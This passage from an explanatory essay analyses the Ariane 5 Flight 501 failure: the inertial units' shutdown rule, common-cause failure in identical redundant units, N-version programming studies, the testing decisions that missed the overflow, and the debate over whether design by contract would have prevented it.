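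Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineering researcher at Imperial College London, gives a more accurate account in *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?* (1997) than Jézéquel and Meyer do, although he too calls the original decision correct. He describes it as a compromise between robustness and processor load that became wrong when the requirements changed. He classes the failure as one of risk management, because nobody reviewed a risky decision as the project evolved. "Correct" is generous for a choice that nobody had fully analysed, even though it did no harm on Ariane 4. His point about review still holds, and the missing justification made such a review less likely. An engineer reading the code for Ariane 5 would have found an ordinary conversion with no note that its safety depended on the flight path.

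## Why did both inertial units stop, and why did the main computer obey an error message?

The overflow itself did little damage, because it affected only one number in a calculation that had served no purpose since lift-off. The rocket was lost because the SRI's specification required the unit to stop its processor after any exception. Both units therefore stopped, and the OBC then treated part of an error report from SRI 2 as a measurement of the rocket's attitude.

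### The shutdown rule

For any kind of exception, the specification required the SRI to report the failure on the databus, store the circumstances in its permanent memory, and shut down its processor. Lions singles out the shutdown as the step that "finally proved fatal", and notes that the supplier was only following the specification.

An SRI that has stopped cannot usefully restart in flight. When its processor stops, the unit loses its running total of the rocket's rotations since it was on the pad, and it cannot measure any rotation that happens while it is off. It can be realigned only while the rocket is motionless. In any case, Flight 501 broke up about two seconds after the units stopped.

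In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 for NASA, about 90% of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that restarting the computer, a common remedy for software trouble, would have cleared the problem in only four incidents, and Flight 501 was not one of them.

The shutdown rule makes sense for random failures, in which one unit fails through wear or chance. If a memory cell in one SRI goes bad and causes an exception, that computer's other results may also be wrong, and a unit that sends believable but false attitude data is more dangerous than one that sends nothing. Stopping the damaged unit does little harm if a healthy spare is already running.

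A systematic failure comes from a fault in the specification or design, which every identical copy shares. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) points out that all software faults are of this kind, because software does not wear out. A program may meet an input it cannot handle at a random time, but every copy that receives the same input will fail on it, so stopping one copy and switching to another achieves nothing.

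Lions traces the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. The engineers assumed that software was correct until it was shown to be at fault. On that assumption, an exception means that the hardware has failed, so the unit should be shut down. The board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods have shown it to be correct. An exception may then come from a design fault in a unit whose hardware is sound, as it did on Flight 501, where the rule shut down both units.

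Engineers design a fault-tolerant system around a fault model, which is a list of the faults it should survive. De Florio (2016) warns in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols* that such a system is no better protected against a fault missing from the list than a system with no protection at all. The SRI's fault model seems to have included only hardware faults.

### How much protection a second unit gives

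Suppose that each SRI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. (This is a figure for illustration, since the board's public report gives none.) If the two units fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the failure of one unit makes the failure of the other no more likely. In practice some causes affect both, such as a power fault, a bad batch of parts or a design mistake. These common-cause failures typically account for one tenth of all failures, according to Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*. If that holds for the SRIs, 1 in 10,000 flights brings a failure that takes out both units together. The other 9 in 10,000 failures of each unit are independent, so the chance of losing both is

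1/10,000 + (9/10,000)² ≈ 0.0001008, or about 1 in 9,900.

The probability that both units fail is now about a hundred times higher than the figure calculated by simple multiplication, and shared causes account for more than 99% of that probability. Adding more identical units barely reduces it. The table gives the probability that every unit fails, on the same assumptions.

| Identical units | All failures independent | 10% of failures shared |
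|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

However many units there are, the chance of losing them all cannot fall below the chance of a shared failure, as Jones stresses.

Even the 10% figure is far too low for a fault in identical software. NASA (2022) warns in training slides that when redundant computers run the same software, a software failure normally affects all of them in the same way at the same time. If failures are independent, the chance that the second SRI fails once the first has is 1 in 1,000, and if 10% of failures are shared, it is about 1 in 10. On Flight 501 it was practically 1, because both SRIs were running the same program on the same rocket, outside the program's operating envelope.

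The 0.05-second gap between the shutdowns suggests that the two units agreed closely. BH took about 29 seconds from lift-off to reach its limit, so the values in the two units differed by about 0.2% if BH grew steadily, or about 0.3% if it grew with the square of time. Some of the gap may also come from the computers running the conversion at slightly different moments. Differences this small could decide which unit stopped first, but they could not have kept either one running, because BH would have gone on rising for another ten seconds.

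The two SRIs were a single point of failure as far as software was concerned, a problem computer scientists had known about for two decades. De Florio quotes Brian Randell, who argued in a 1975 paper that software needs "not simple replication of programs but redundancy of design". The inquiry board drew a similar lesson in its eighth recommendation, asking the project to reconsider which components are critical and to include failures of software origin, particularly single-point failures.

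### How the OBC came to steer by an error report

Retellings often get the order of the two failures wrong. Carrone, for example, writes that the first computer shut down and passed control to its twin, which then failed too. In fact the backup, SRI 1, stopped first, in the data cycle before SRI 2 failed, so no handover ever took place. (Le Lann puts the gap between the failures at 72 milliseconds, which is actually the length of a data cycle.)

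The OBC therefore kept reading data from SRI 2, including its diagnostic bit pattern. Lions does not give the pattern or explain exactly how it passed for a measurement. In general, though, the same sixteen bits on a databus can represent an angle, a velocity or a fault code. The receiving program must determine which, often from the bits' position in the message. If the sender puts a fault code where an angle belongs, the receiver will use it as an angle in its calculations.

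An invented example shows how badly this can go. Suppose that a 16-bit signed integer gives the rocket's angle, with the full range of the format covering −180 to +180 degrees. A failed unit now sends the pattern 0101010101010101 in that place. Read as a whole number, this is 21,845, which the receiver converts to

21,845 ÷ 32,768 × 180 ≈ 120 degrees.

If its intended angle was zero, a rocket pointing exactly where it should would seem to be 120 degrees off course. Steering programs generally move the nozzles further for a larger deviation, so an error this large would push them to the limit of their travel.

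Something similar happened on Flight 501. The OBC's correction for an imaginary deviation created a real one, which neither SRI was working to measure.

Checking whether the data were physically possible might have caught the false reading. In the invented example, the rocket would have had to turn 120 degrees in one 72-millisecond cycle, a rate of nearly 1,700 degrees a second. But the OBC would still have had no good data, and Lions concludes that the loss of the mission was inevitable once both SRIs had failed. If the OBC had ignored the error message and held the nozzles still, the rocket might have flown a little further before it went out of control.

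### What the designers assumed about a failed unit

Le Lann argues that the underlying mistake was that nobody had specified how an SRI might fail. He infers that the designers assumed, without saying so, that a failed SRI would go silent, which he calls "crash-only" behaviour, and that no more than one SRI would fail during a flight. Both assumptions were wrong for Flight 501, because both units failed and SRI 2 sent false values.

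The number of units a system needs depends on how they can fail. If a failed unit always goes silent, the OBC can safely use data from any unit that is still sending it. Surviving f failures then takes f + 1 units, or two for one failure. If a failed unit may send wrong values instead, two units are not enough, because the OBC cannot determine which one is right when they disagree. It needs a majority of correct units, which takes at least 2f + 1 units, or three for one failure.

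Ariane 5 had two SRIs, so its design depended on a failed unit staying silent. But the shutdown rule required a failing SRI to send a report over the same databus as the flight data. This was safe only if the OBC could tell the two apart. Le Lann says the engineers should have listed flight data and exception reports as separate kinds of event and given the OBC a separate task for each. The flight program would then never have received the diagnostic pattern, and a failed SRI would have been silent as far as that program was concerned.

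He accepts that this would not have saved Flight 501, but he regards the missing separation as a hidden fault that could destroy a later rocket, though he does not describe how. One possibility is that a single SRI fails and the OBC steers by its error report for a cycle or two before switching to the working backup. Even a brief false command could be dangerous, because a small movement of the nozzles can break up the rocket.

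Prokop's survey supports his general point. The software produced wrong output in 47 of the 55 incidents (85%) and went silent in only eight. Prokop puts Flight 501 in the wrong-output group. The survey probably exaggerates the difference, because it covers incidents that did harm or came close to it. If a computer goes silent and its backup takes over smoothly, the event is unlikely to become well known. Still, given these figures, it is risky to assume without proof that a failing computer will go silent.

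### Would a different backup have survived?

A third identical SRI, with a vote among the three, would protect against one unit that sends wrong values. Some systems have more units, such as the American Space Shuttle, which Le Lann cites as having four redundant computers and a spare. But on Flight 501 a third SRI would have run the same program, measured the same motion and stopped at almost the same moment. If all three had then sent the same diagnostic pattern, a simple majority vote would have accepted it. Le Lann also says that more units would not have prevented the failure. In his view, redundant units must differ unless engineers have proved that the design contains no faults.

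One way to make them differ is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. The method should be highly reliable if the teams make unrelated mistakes, because their programs would then rarely fail on the same input. The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

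The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. That total was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

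Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This gives the same answer in exact mathematics, but the programs worked with limited precision and gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Studying at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since every common fault in the early analysis involved programs from both universities.

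Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small problem, and they concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support that conclusion. They found 429 coincident failures among 48 programs where independence predicted 115, yet majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

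Independently written SRI software might therefore have saved Flight 501, depending on what the two teams shared. Both would have worked from a specification that kept the alignment function running after lift-off, left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. But they could have differed in how they stored BH and whether they guarded it, and one program with a guard or a 32-bit integer would have kept one SRI working. However, O'Halloran's recollection that BH went out on a 16-bit bus suggests that the equipment might have led both teams to choose the same format.

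Other evidence points to the specification as a source of shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 equivalent programs. Only two of the shared faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused any of the shared faults in their experiment, but they had used experience from an earlier experiment to remove its ambiguities. In Prokop's survey, 40% of the incidents involved missing code, often because nobody had foreseen the need for it. Prokop concludes that a dissimilar backup should start from different requirements. For the SRI, that would have meant asking a second team what the rocket needed from the unit in flight, which did not include alignment.

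### Should a sensor keep sending doubtful data?

In recommendation R3, the board instead says that no sensor, such as the SRI, should be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". Lions suggests that the SRI computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. Those estimates would probably have been accurate, because the fault was in the alignment function and the rocket had been steering normally until the processors stopped.

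Carrone, writing about protecting particle accelerators, gives nearly the opposite advice. He says it is better to treat an input that seems wrong as failed, because nobody knows why the data make no sense and a guess would hide the error. Both pieces of advice are reasonable for their machines. Operators can generally protect an accelerator by stopping its beam. Knight and Leveson describe two other systems that could acceptably stop. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their results kept disagreeing, since the crew had backup procedures. A Swedish railway system switched its signals to red. A rocket that has just left the pad has no comparable safe state, so an imperfect attitude estimate is usually better than none.

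But bad data can be worse than no data. Prokop's list includes a Qantas Airbus A330 that pitched down in 2008 after spikes in its sensor data, seriously injuring 12 people. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software responded to faulty sensor input. The solar observatory SOHO went into a spin and lost contact with the ground after its software used data from a gyroscope that had no power. Requiring sensors to always send something would not have prevented any of these failures, and SRI 2 was still transmitting when the rocket turned sideways.

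R3 therefore needs a companion rule that it does not spell out. A sensor that has detected a fault should mark its data as doubtful, and the receiving computer should take that into account. The OBC can then switch to the other SRI if that one is healthy, or use the best estimate available if neither is fully healthy. This puts the choice in the OBC, which receives data from both units, whereas the shutdown rule made each SRI stop whether or not the other was still working.

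ESA adopted the main idea quickly. In *Ariane 501* (1996), a press release about the board's findings, it promised to change the SRI's response to faults so that the processor would not shut down. De Dalmau and Gigou report that engineers then modified the exception handling for this purpose. As a further precaution, if a processor did stop, its output would freeze at the last valid values.

Frozen values are safer than a diagnostic pattern, but only for a short time. If the rocket is turning at 2 degrees a second, a frozen attitude is off by 2 degrees after one second and 10 degrees after five. The OBC also cannot detect the effect of its corrections, so if the last valid reading showed the rocket slightly off course, it may keep correcting after the rocket has turned past the right direction.

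The board's recommendation R6 fits the fault on Flight 501 more closely. In it, the board asks engineers to consider confining exceptions to the task in which they occur, and to provide backups. If only the alignment task had stopped, the OBC would have received good data instead of a last valid value. Engineers would still have to decide, for each task, whether the rest of the unit could work without it. If the exception had occurred in the attitude calculation itself, confining it would have left the SRI running with no new attitude to send.

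## Why did tests and reviews miss the fault?

Nobody ran the SRI's software through a simulated Ariane 5 flight until after the rocket had exploded. The supplier's tests of real SRIs did not include the new trajectory. The system engineers simulated that trajectory many times, but they used software models in place of the SRIs. The overflow could appear in testing only if someone ran a real SRI on the new trajectory, and the reviewers did not realise that nobody had done this.

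### Four levels of testing

Ariane 5's flight control system went through four levels of qualification, the formal process of showing that equipment is fit to fly. Lions lists them as equipment, software, stage integration and system validation. The engineers started with single units and worked up to the whole control system. At each level they checked what they could not check at the one before, aiming to cover everything by the end.

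Dividing checks among successive levels of testing avoids a lot of repeated work, but it is reliable only if each level covers its share. If engineers wrongly believe that an earlier level has dealt with something, they have no reason to test it again. After the failure, ESA promised to make successive tests overlap deliberately.

The software level of this scheme covered only the OBC's program, so the SRI's program had to be qualified along with the unit that contained it. De Dalmau and Gigou explain that the project treated each piece of equipment as a single item, and software embedded in it appeared only in the functional specification for the hardware. Engineers did not study that software in the same detail, and they knew too little about how it might affect programs elsewhere in the rocket.

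### Testing the unit without the flight

According to Lions, the equipment tests on the SRI covered all environmental factors and went beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. Tests such as shaking or heating a unit are good at finding weak joints and parts that fail when hot. But a unit on a vibration table never builds up a lasting horizontal velocity, so BH would probably have stayed small however hard the unit was shaken. No test subjected the SRI to the countdown, flight sequence and trajectory of Ariane 5.

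Such a test faced a physical obstacle. Flight 501 had climbed about 3.5 km when the SRIs stopped, and a rig that reproduced the same sustained acceleration would have had to carry the unit about as far. A centrifuge can sustain that acceleration in a small space, but it also spins the unit, which the gyroscopes would sense. The Lions report accepts that only a real flight can realistically test an SRI as a sealed box.

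Engineers can avoid this problem by opening the unit and replacing the accelerometers' output with artificial signals calculated from the predicted flight. The gyroscopes can stay in use, because rotation takes up no room and a turntable can reproduce the rocket's turns. The software then does the same arithmetic as it would in flight. Lions concludes that this test would have exposed the fault if the supplier had run it, or if the customer had run it before accepting the unit.

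That confidence seems justified, because the investigators reproduced the shutdowns in a simulation after the accident. They used the trajectory that Flight 501 flew. An earlier test would have used the predicted trajectory, but the two were close. De Dalmau and Gigou report that at one point in the climb the rocket was moving at 0.53 times the speed of sound instead of the predicted 0.56. Since the planned flight was slightly faster, BH would probably have overflowed a little sooner in the test.

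The timing of the countdown mattered too. The alignment function ran for 50 seconds from the start of flight mode, and BH needed about 29 seconds of flight to reach its limit. So the simulated lift-off had to come within

50 − 29 = 21 seconds

of the start of flight mode. On the real rocket it came after 10.5 seconds. If the testers had left the unit in flight mode for half a minute before starting the simulated motion, the alignment function would have finished in time and the SRI would have passed.

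Lions attributes the missing test mainly to the SRI's specification, which omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory by agreement among the partners. Engineers qualify a unit against its specification, so an SRI could meet every requirement without being tested on the new trajectory.

### The limits that nobody declared

The specification also did not list the restrictions on use that arose from how the supplier had built the SRI. Lions says such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that it would have revealed any conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

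A customer cannot write this kind of restriction into the original requirements, because it arises only when the supplier makes a design choice, such as storing BH in 16 bits. For the SRI, the supplier could have declared, without knowing anything about Ariane 5, that the unit would shut down if BH went above 32,767 while the alignment function was running. If the supplier had also explained how BH related to the rocket's motion, someone with the trajectory could have worked out whether Ariane 5 would exceed that limit.

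The declaration would have taken little extra work, because the engineers had already identified the three variables they were leaving unguarded. They might still have omitted BH, since they thought it had a large margin. This is a good reason to make the declaration mandatory, whatever the supplier thinks of the margin.

### Simulating the flight without the unit

The other main chance to find the fault was at the Functional Simulation Facility (ISF), on the site of the Industrial Architect, the contractor responsible for making the rocket's equipment work together. Engineers there ran closed-loop tests, in which the OBC sent commands to the nozzles, another computer simulated how the rocket would respond, and the resulting measurements went back to the OBC.

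The engineers simulated many complete flights in this way. Some followed the planned trajectory. In others, they varied the atmosphere or the rocket's characteristics, or introduced equipment failures to test whether the system would isolate them and recover. Much of the equipment in the loop was real, but specially written software modules replaced the two SRIs.

A module like this can pass the simulated rocket's attitude and velocity to the OBC in the right format without an alignment function, and ESA confirms that the simulations left that function out. There was then no BH to convert, so no overflow could occur, however many times the engineers simulated the planned flight. Sommerville (2000), in the lecture slides *Ariane 5 launcher failure*, also connects this to the specification, explaining that the simulators did not generate the error because no requirement called for it.

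The tests of equipment failures had a similar weakness, because a model of a failing SRI can fail only in ways its makers have thought of. The Lions report does not describe what the models sent to the OBC in those tests, but it seems unlikely that anyone had programmed both models to stop together and one to send a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data.

Engineers connected a real SRI to the OBC in some open-loop tests, where the OBC's commands had no effect on what the SRI measured. The board understood these tests to be checks of the wiring and of basic communication over the databus. They could show that messages arrived in the proper form, but not that the SRI would keep working throughout the flight.

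An automatic check in the SRI's code would not have helped the testers either. Garlington argues in the *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that a check that reports an excessive BH helps in testing only if some test produces one, and none of these tests did.

### The 1992 decision

The project originally intended to put real SRIs in the loop, and there were two ways to do it. The first was to mount the unit on a table that turned about three axes, so that its gyroscopes sensed real rotation, and to replace the accelerometers' output with simulated signals. This would probably have been accurate but was quite expensive. The second was to keep the unit still and simulate the output of both the gyroscopes and the accelerometers. This was cheaper, but its accuracy depended on the quality of the simulated signals.

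Either method would have exercised the complete SRI software and much of the electronics. The cheaper one was as good as the other for finding the overflow, because the fault lay in how the software handled the numbers, not in the sensors that produced them. When the project defined its approach to testing, it recognised the importance of having the SRIs in the loop and chose the cheaper method. It reversed that decision in 1992, four years before the flight.

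Lions records four reasons for leaving the real SRIs out of the tests at the ISF. One was that the SRIs should count as fully qualified at equipment level. Another was that the navigation software in the OBC depends on precise SRI measurements, and the electronics that created the test signals at the ISF could not match that precision. This matters when checking how accurately a rocket reaches orbit, because small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a velocity error of 6 metres per second after ten minutes.

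The project also argued that it could simulate failure modes only with a model, not with real equipment. The last reason was that the SRI worked on a base period of 1 millisecond and the ISF's simulation on one of 6 milliseconds. The SRI would have needed six values for every one the simulation produced, and the interface electronics would have had to supply the other five. This made the electronics more complex and might have reduced the precision further.

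The board called these arguments "technically valid" but saw a definite risk in assuming that the SRI had been validated by its own qualification or by its use on Ariane 4. It said that a system test should verify the whole system for its particular application, not just the interfaces. It would have been better to accept less accuracy and get the test's other benefits, because analysis and computer simulation could demonstrate the guidance system's precision separately.

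The numbers support the board. If the test signals had made BH 1% too low, and BH grew steadily, the overflow would have come about 0.3 seconds late, while the alignment function still had about ten seconds to run. The timing mismatch mattered even less for this fault. At a horizontal acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, a high figure for so early in the flight, velocity changes by only 0.06 metres per second in 6 milliseconds. The project could have used models to test failure modes and real SRIs to simulate the planned flight.

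The main argument for simulating the SRIs was the claim that they were already qualified. The Lions report accepts that engineers may replace equipment with a simulator, but only after checking carefully that earlier tests covered everything the simulator leaves out. The equipment tests had not covered Ariane 5's trajectory. Anyone who compared the SRI's test list with the planned flight should have been able to see this, even without knowing about the software fault.

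A detailed simulation of the SRI would also have been cheaper than either of the two methods. It could have run the SRI's actual program on another computer, without special electronics to imitate the sensors, and the investigators did much the same after the accident. The board notes that the project used neither such a simulation nor the real SRI. Using the real hardware was evidently feasible too, since by early 1997, according to de Dalmau and Gigou, the ISF had interfaces for a real SRI processor and for a gyroscope platform on a turntable.

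Lions writes that an equipment-level test "would" have exposed the fault but that including the SRI in the system simulations "could" have, and he does not explain the difference. Garlington, who had worked on projects that combined inertial units with flight controls, is more confident that an integrated test would have caught it. He seems right if the test had reproduced the countdown timing. The simulated rocket would then have lost control half a minute after lift-off on an ordinary flight, which testers would have found hard to miss.

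### Did cost or delay remove the test?

In a March 1997 newsgroup post, Eachus says that the project planned to verify the reused SRI by testing, but cancelled the test rig because it was too expensive and behind schedule. He gives no source. His account resembles the 1992 reversal, and budgets may well have played a part, but neither cost nor delay is among the four reasons Lions records. Those are the explanations the board received, so they do not rule out a motive that nobody mentioned.

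FlightGlobal's *What went wrong* says that Flight 501 carried Ariane 4 units "for cost reasons", but that explains why the units were chosen, not why they were left out of the simulations. Eachus's claim remains unconfirmed.

He also says that the project reused the software without a requirements review, and that even a cursory review of the specification would have caught the problem. The second claim is doubtful because the specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory.

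### Why the reviews did not help

The Lions inquiry board regarded reviews as the most important way to prevent failures. The Ariane 5 reviews took place at all levels, involved all the major partners and outside experts, and dealt with thousands of problems. But the reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the SRI software or realise that the tests could not reveal those limits. They also missed what might happen if the alignment function kept running in flight. The board therefore called the review process a contributory factor in the failure.

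One reason is that no single group was well placed to see the fault. Garlington points out that the SRI's design was internally consistent and failed only in combination with the rest of the rocket. Because the rest of the rocket was another company's responsibility, the supplier's reviewers may not have had the necessary expertise. A separate quality assurance team might not have done better, since in his experience such teams are often more effective at catching breaches of procedure than technical faults. The main contractor had the trajectory but had taken part in the decision to leave it out, and Garlington suggests that the person reviewing the SRI might even have made that decision.

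The board recommended that reviews consider the substance of arguments "rather than check that verifications have been made", which hints at a further weakness in the earlier reviews. If reviewers checked only that verifications had been made, a statement that the SRI was qualified at equipment level would have been enough, because the supplier had done the qualification tests.

Other spacecraft have been lost because knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares Flight 501 with four later cases and lists inadequate reviews and flawed test environments among their common factors. In one of these cases, Mars Polar Lander, engineers knew that the touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not describe this, and the software designers did not allow for it. The lander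 was most likely lost because its software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson studied only accidents, so her comparison cannot show how often projects with similar gaps succeed.

### How much of this is hindsight?

In Furniss's report on the inquiry, Luton, the head of ESA, said, "Somebody should have found the error." O'Halloran, who had examined the code for the board, was more forgiving in the 2020 interview *The Ariane 5 Failure*, saying, "When you look at it, it's kind of obvious… except it wasn't."

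O'Halloran's view is fair to the people who read the code, since nothing there explained the risk. Lions also says design errors of this type are obviously not easy to detect in a review.

This argument is much less convincing as a defence of the tests. Engineers could have run the SRI through the planned flight without suspecting BH or foreseeing that Ariane 5 would not need the alignment function after lift-off. The case for such a test also predated the accident, since the project had decided to include the SRIs in testing before it changed its mind in 1992.

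The more general defence that no project can test everything is weak here, because the fault on Flight 501 needed only a normal countdown and the first 30 seconds of a normal flight. Nuseibeh notes that testing can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none. Le Lann adds that projects usually stop testing after an arbitrary length of time, and he would rather have engineers prove a design correct before they build it. Both points matter a great deal for faults that need a rare combination of events.

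## Was it an error of programming, reuse or system engineering?

Most writers on Flight 501 accept the inquiry board's account of what happened but disagree about what kind of error it was. The board blamed the SRI's software, Jézéquel and Meyer blamed the way engineers had reused it, and Le Lann blamed the engineering of the rocket as a whole. The disagreement matters because each diagnosis leads to a different remedy, and some of those remedies would have protected only this flight.

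### The board's verdict

Lions attributes the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software" of the SRI. The public report does not separate the two kinds of error, but the division is fairly clear. The specification kept the alignment function running after lift-off, left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. The design left the conversion of BH unprotected. Lions adds that software is a very detailed design and does not fail the way a mechanical part does. Both SRIs correctly carried out instructions that were wrong for Ariane 5.

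Le Lann complains that the board blamed poor software engineering. This fairly describes the board's one-sentence verdict but not its 14 recommendations. Two of them are for changes a programmer could not have made, namely including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements (R10) and establishing clear authority and simple interfaces among the partners in the programme (R14).

### A contract for the conversion

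Jézéquel and Meyer blame the failure on reuse, specifically on the lack of any exact specification attached to the reused module. They reach this diagnosis by ruling out management, because the project had systematic procedures, and the programming language, because Ada could have caught the exception. They also rule out the design and the code, because the analysis behind the missing guard was right for Ariane 4, and testing, because nobody can test everything. They conclude that without an exact specification, it is probably safer to write software again than to reuse it.

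Their remedy is design by contract, a method that Meyer built into his programming language, Eiffel. A contract records what a piece of software needs from whoever calls it and what it delivers in return. The need is a precondition, the delivery is a postcondition, and an invariant is something that must always stay true. A contract for the BH conversion could look like this:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER
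    require
        horizontal_bias >= -32768
        horizontal_bias <= 32767
    ensure
        Result = horizontal_bias.rounded
```

The two lines under "require" are the precondition. Jézéquel and Meyer's printed example has only an upper limit, although its number types are correct, unlike those in their online version. The two-sided limit comes from Robert Baber, a software engineer at McMaster University, who derives it by working backwards from the result. The 16-bit result has to equal the rounded input and can only be a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, so the rounded input must lie in that range before the conversion. An input of 32,767.4 is doubtful because it could become either 32,767 or 32,768. Baber avoids this problem by applying the limits to the unrounded number.

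Someone planning a flight path cannot use a limit of 32,767 on its own. Baber says the developers did not trace such limits back to the values from which the program had calculated the number. For BH, they would have had to convert the 16-bit limit into a limit on horizontal velocity during alignment, which an engineer could then have compared with Ariane 5's trajectory. Writing the precondition is only the first step towards this conversion, which would have exposed the fault.

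Jézéquel and Meyer think a contract would probably have saved the rocket. The computer can check a contract's precondition during tests or in flight, and reviewers can read it as part of the documentation. Jézéquel and Meyer expect that the project would have switched off the checks in flight to save processor time, so they rely mostly on the reviewers. They argue that any competent team would have compared every call with its precondition and found the mismatch at once.

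### Would anyone have acted on it?

Garlington doubts each of the three uses. In his *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, he lists five things that had to go right before documentation could help:

- An engineer writes the precondition, and writes it correctly.
- The reviewers have the expertise to see the problem.
- They read the code and not just other documents.
- They pick out this precondition from all the others.
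- They have the necessary information about Ariane 5.

A chain like this is weaker than any of its links. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded (an invented figure), the chance that all five succeed is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Each step would need about an 87% chance of succeeding for the whole chain to be more likely than not to work. The last step looks the weakest, because the partners had deliberately left the trajectory out of the specification.

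The first step is also harder than it looks. Garlington points out that BH measured an error and so should never have been negative. A precondition that allows −20,000 would prevent an overflow but still accept a meaningless value. The programmer has to decide whether the contract should only prevent overflow or also reject meaningless values, and this may be the same programmer who overlooked the problem originally.

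Garlington also objects to checks that engineers switch on for tests and off for flight. Removing them changes the program's timing, so a fault that depends on timing may appear only in the version that flies. He had also documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with checks on and wrong code with them off. Testing both versions would solve this but would take time from other tests. Nick Leaton, an Eiffel user, replied that a compiler can easily switch off assertions, and that nobody should write safety-critical software with a compiler they don't trust. Garlington's argument is stronger because it rests on faults he had found in practice. But it applies only to executable checks, since reviewers can read a precondition even if the computer never evaluates it.

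Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, gives the strongest answer to the point about missing information. In design by contract, the customer must ensure that a precondition holds, and the SRI's customer was the main contractor, which did have the trajectory. Meyer argues that a team used to the method checks calls against contracts routinely, so even an imperfect quality process would probably include this check. That makes several of Garlington's five steps more likely, but it isn't conclusive, because the main contractor had also agreed to leave the trajectory out and had no reason to expect a problem.

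Eachus (1997), in *Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract*, objects instead that the assertion had existed, but managers at several levels decided to drop it because on Ariane 4 only a hardware failure could make BH that large. Condic, another software engineer in the newsgroup debate, similarly explains that a value so far outside the flight profile suggested a bad sensor, so the unit should hand over to the other one. Lions gives a different reason, the supposedly large margin, but in all three accounts engineers on the original project knew the conversion could fail.

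If so, the main value of a contract would have been to pass that knowledge on to the Ariane 5 engineers. De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, distinguishes environments that behave in ways the designer never anticipated from the "Hidden Intelligence syndrome", in which designers conceal or discard an important assumption to keep a system simple. A precondition can do little about the first problem, because nobody writes down a limit they have not thought of, but it is a good remedy for the second if the next project's engineers read it.

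Jézéquel later said that the article had claimed much less than Garlington supposed. On a web page collecting comments by Robert Dewar, a prominent supporter of Ada, and others, he writes that the two-page article was meant only to raise interest in contracts for reused components. He agrees that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent such a failure, but thinks it is necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new setting. This is a much more defensible position, but the article claimed somewhat more. Its "Probably yes" is a prediction about Flight 501, and the article ends by saying that effective reuse requires design by contract. Wes Groleau, a senior software engineer, suggested replacing "probably would have" with "might have", which fits the evidence better.

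### What exactly did the engineers reuse?

Jézéquel and Meyer write about a reused software module, but David Gillon, replying to Meyer in 2000, points out that the project had reused a whole hardware unit, the SRI. The project treated the SRI as ready-made and assumed that the Ariane 4 requirements still applied. The mistake therefore happened outside the SRI's development. Contracts in the SRI's program would have helped only if the people who chose the unit had used the same method across the rest of Ariane 5.

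Meyer answers that contracts also work for a box. Eiffel programmers routinely write them for software built with other tools. He argues that anyone reusing something without a contract should first find out its conditions of use.

Another participant, Joachim Durchholz, sketched such a contract. It lets a program read the SRI's position measurements only if the rocket's velocity is no more than 3,600, with no unit given. The sketch was only a rough outline, but it shows how easily a sensible contract could have missed the fault. Flight 501 was moving at only about 230 metres per second when the SRIs stopped, well within the limit if the limit was in metres per second. SRIs on Ariane 4 had kept working at far higher speeds later in the climb, when the alignment function was no longer running. To catch the fault, the contract needed a condition something like "BH must not exceed 32,767 during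 the first 50 seconds of flight mode". To write that, the customer would have needed to know that a routine for the launch pad was still running in flight.

The customer and the supplier therefore each had half of what the contract needed. Gillon's point is compatible with the idea of a contract, but it places the difficulty in the relationship between the two companies rather than in the programming language.

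Rewriting the software, as Jézéquel and Meyer recommend when there is no specification, might not have prevented the failure. In the interview *The Ariane 5 Failure*, board member Colin O'Halloran says that engineers redeveloped the inertial system but faithfully reproduced what Ariane 4 had required.

### A requirements error, with some blame for the language

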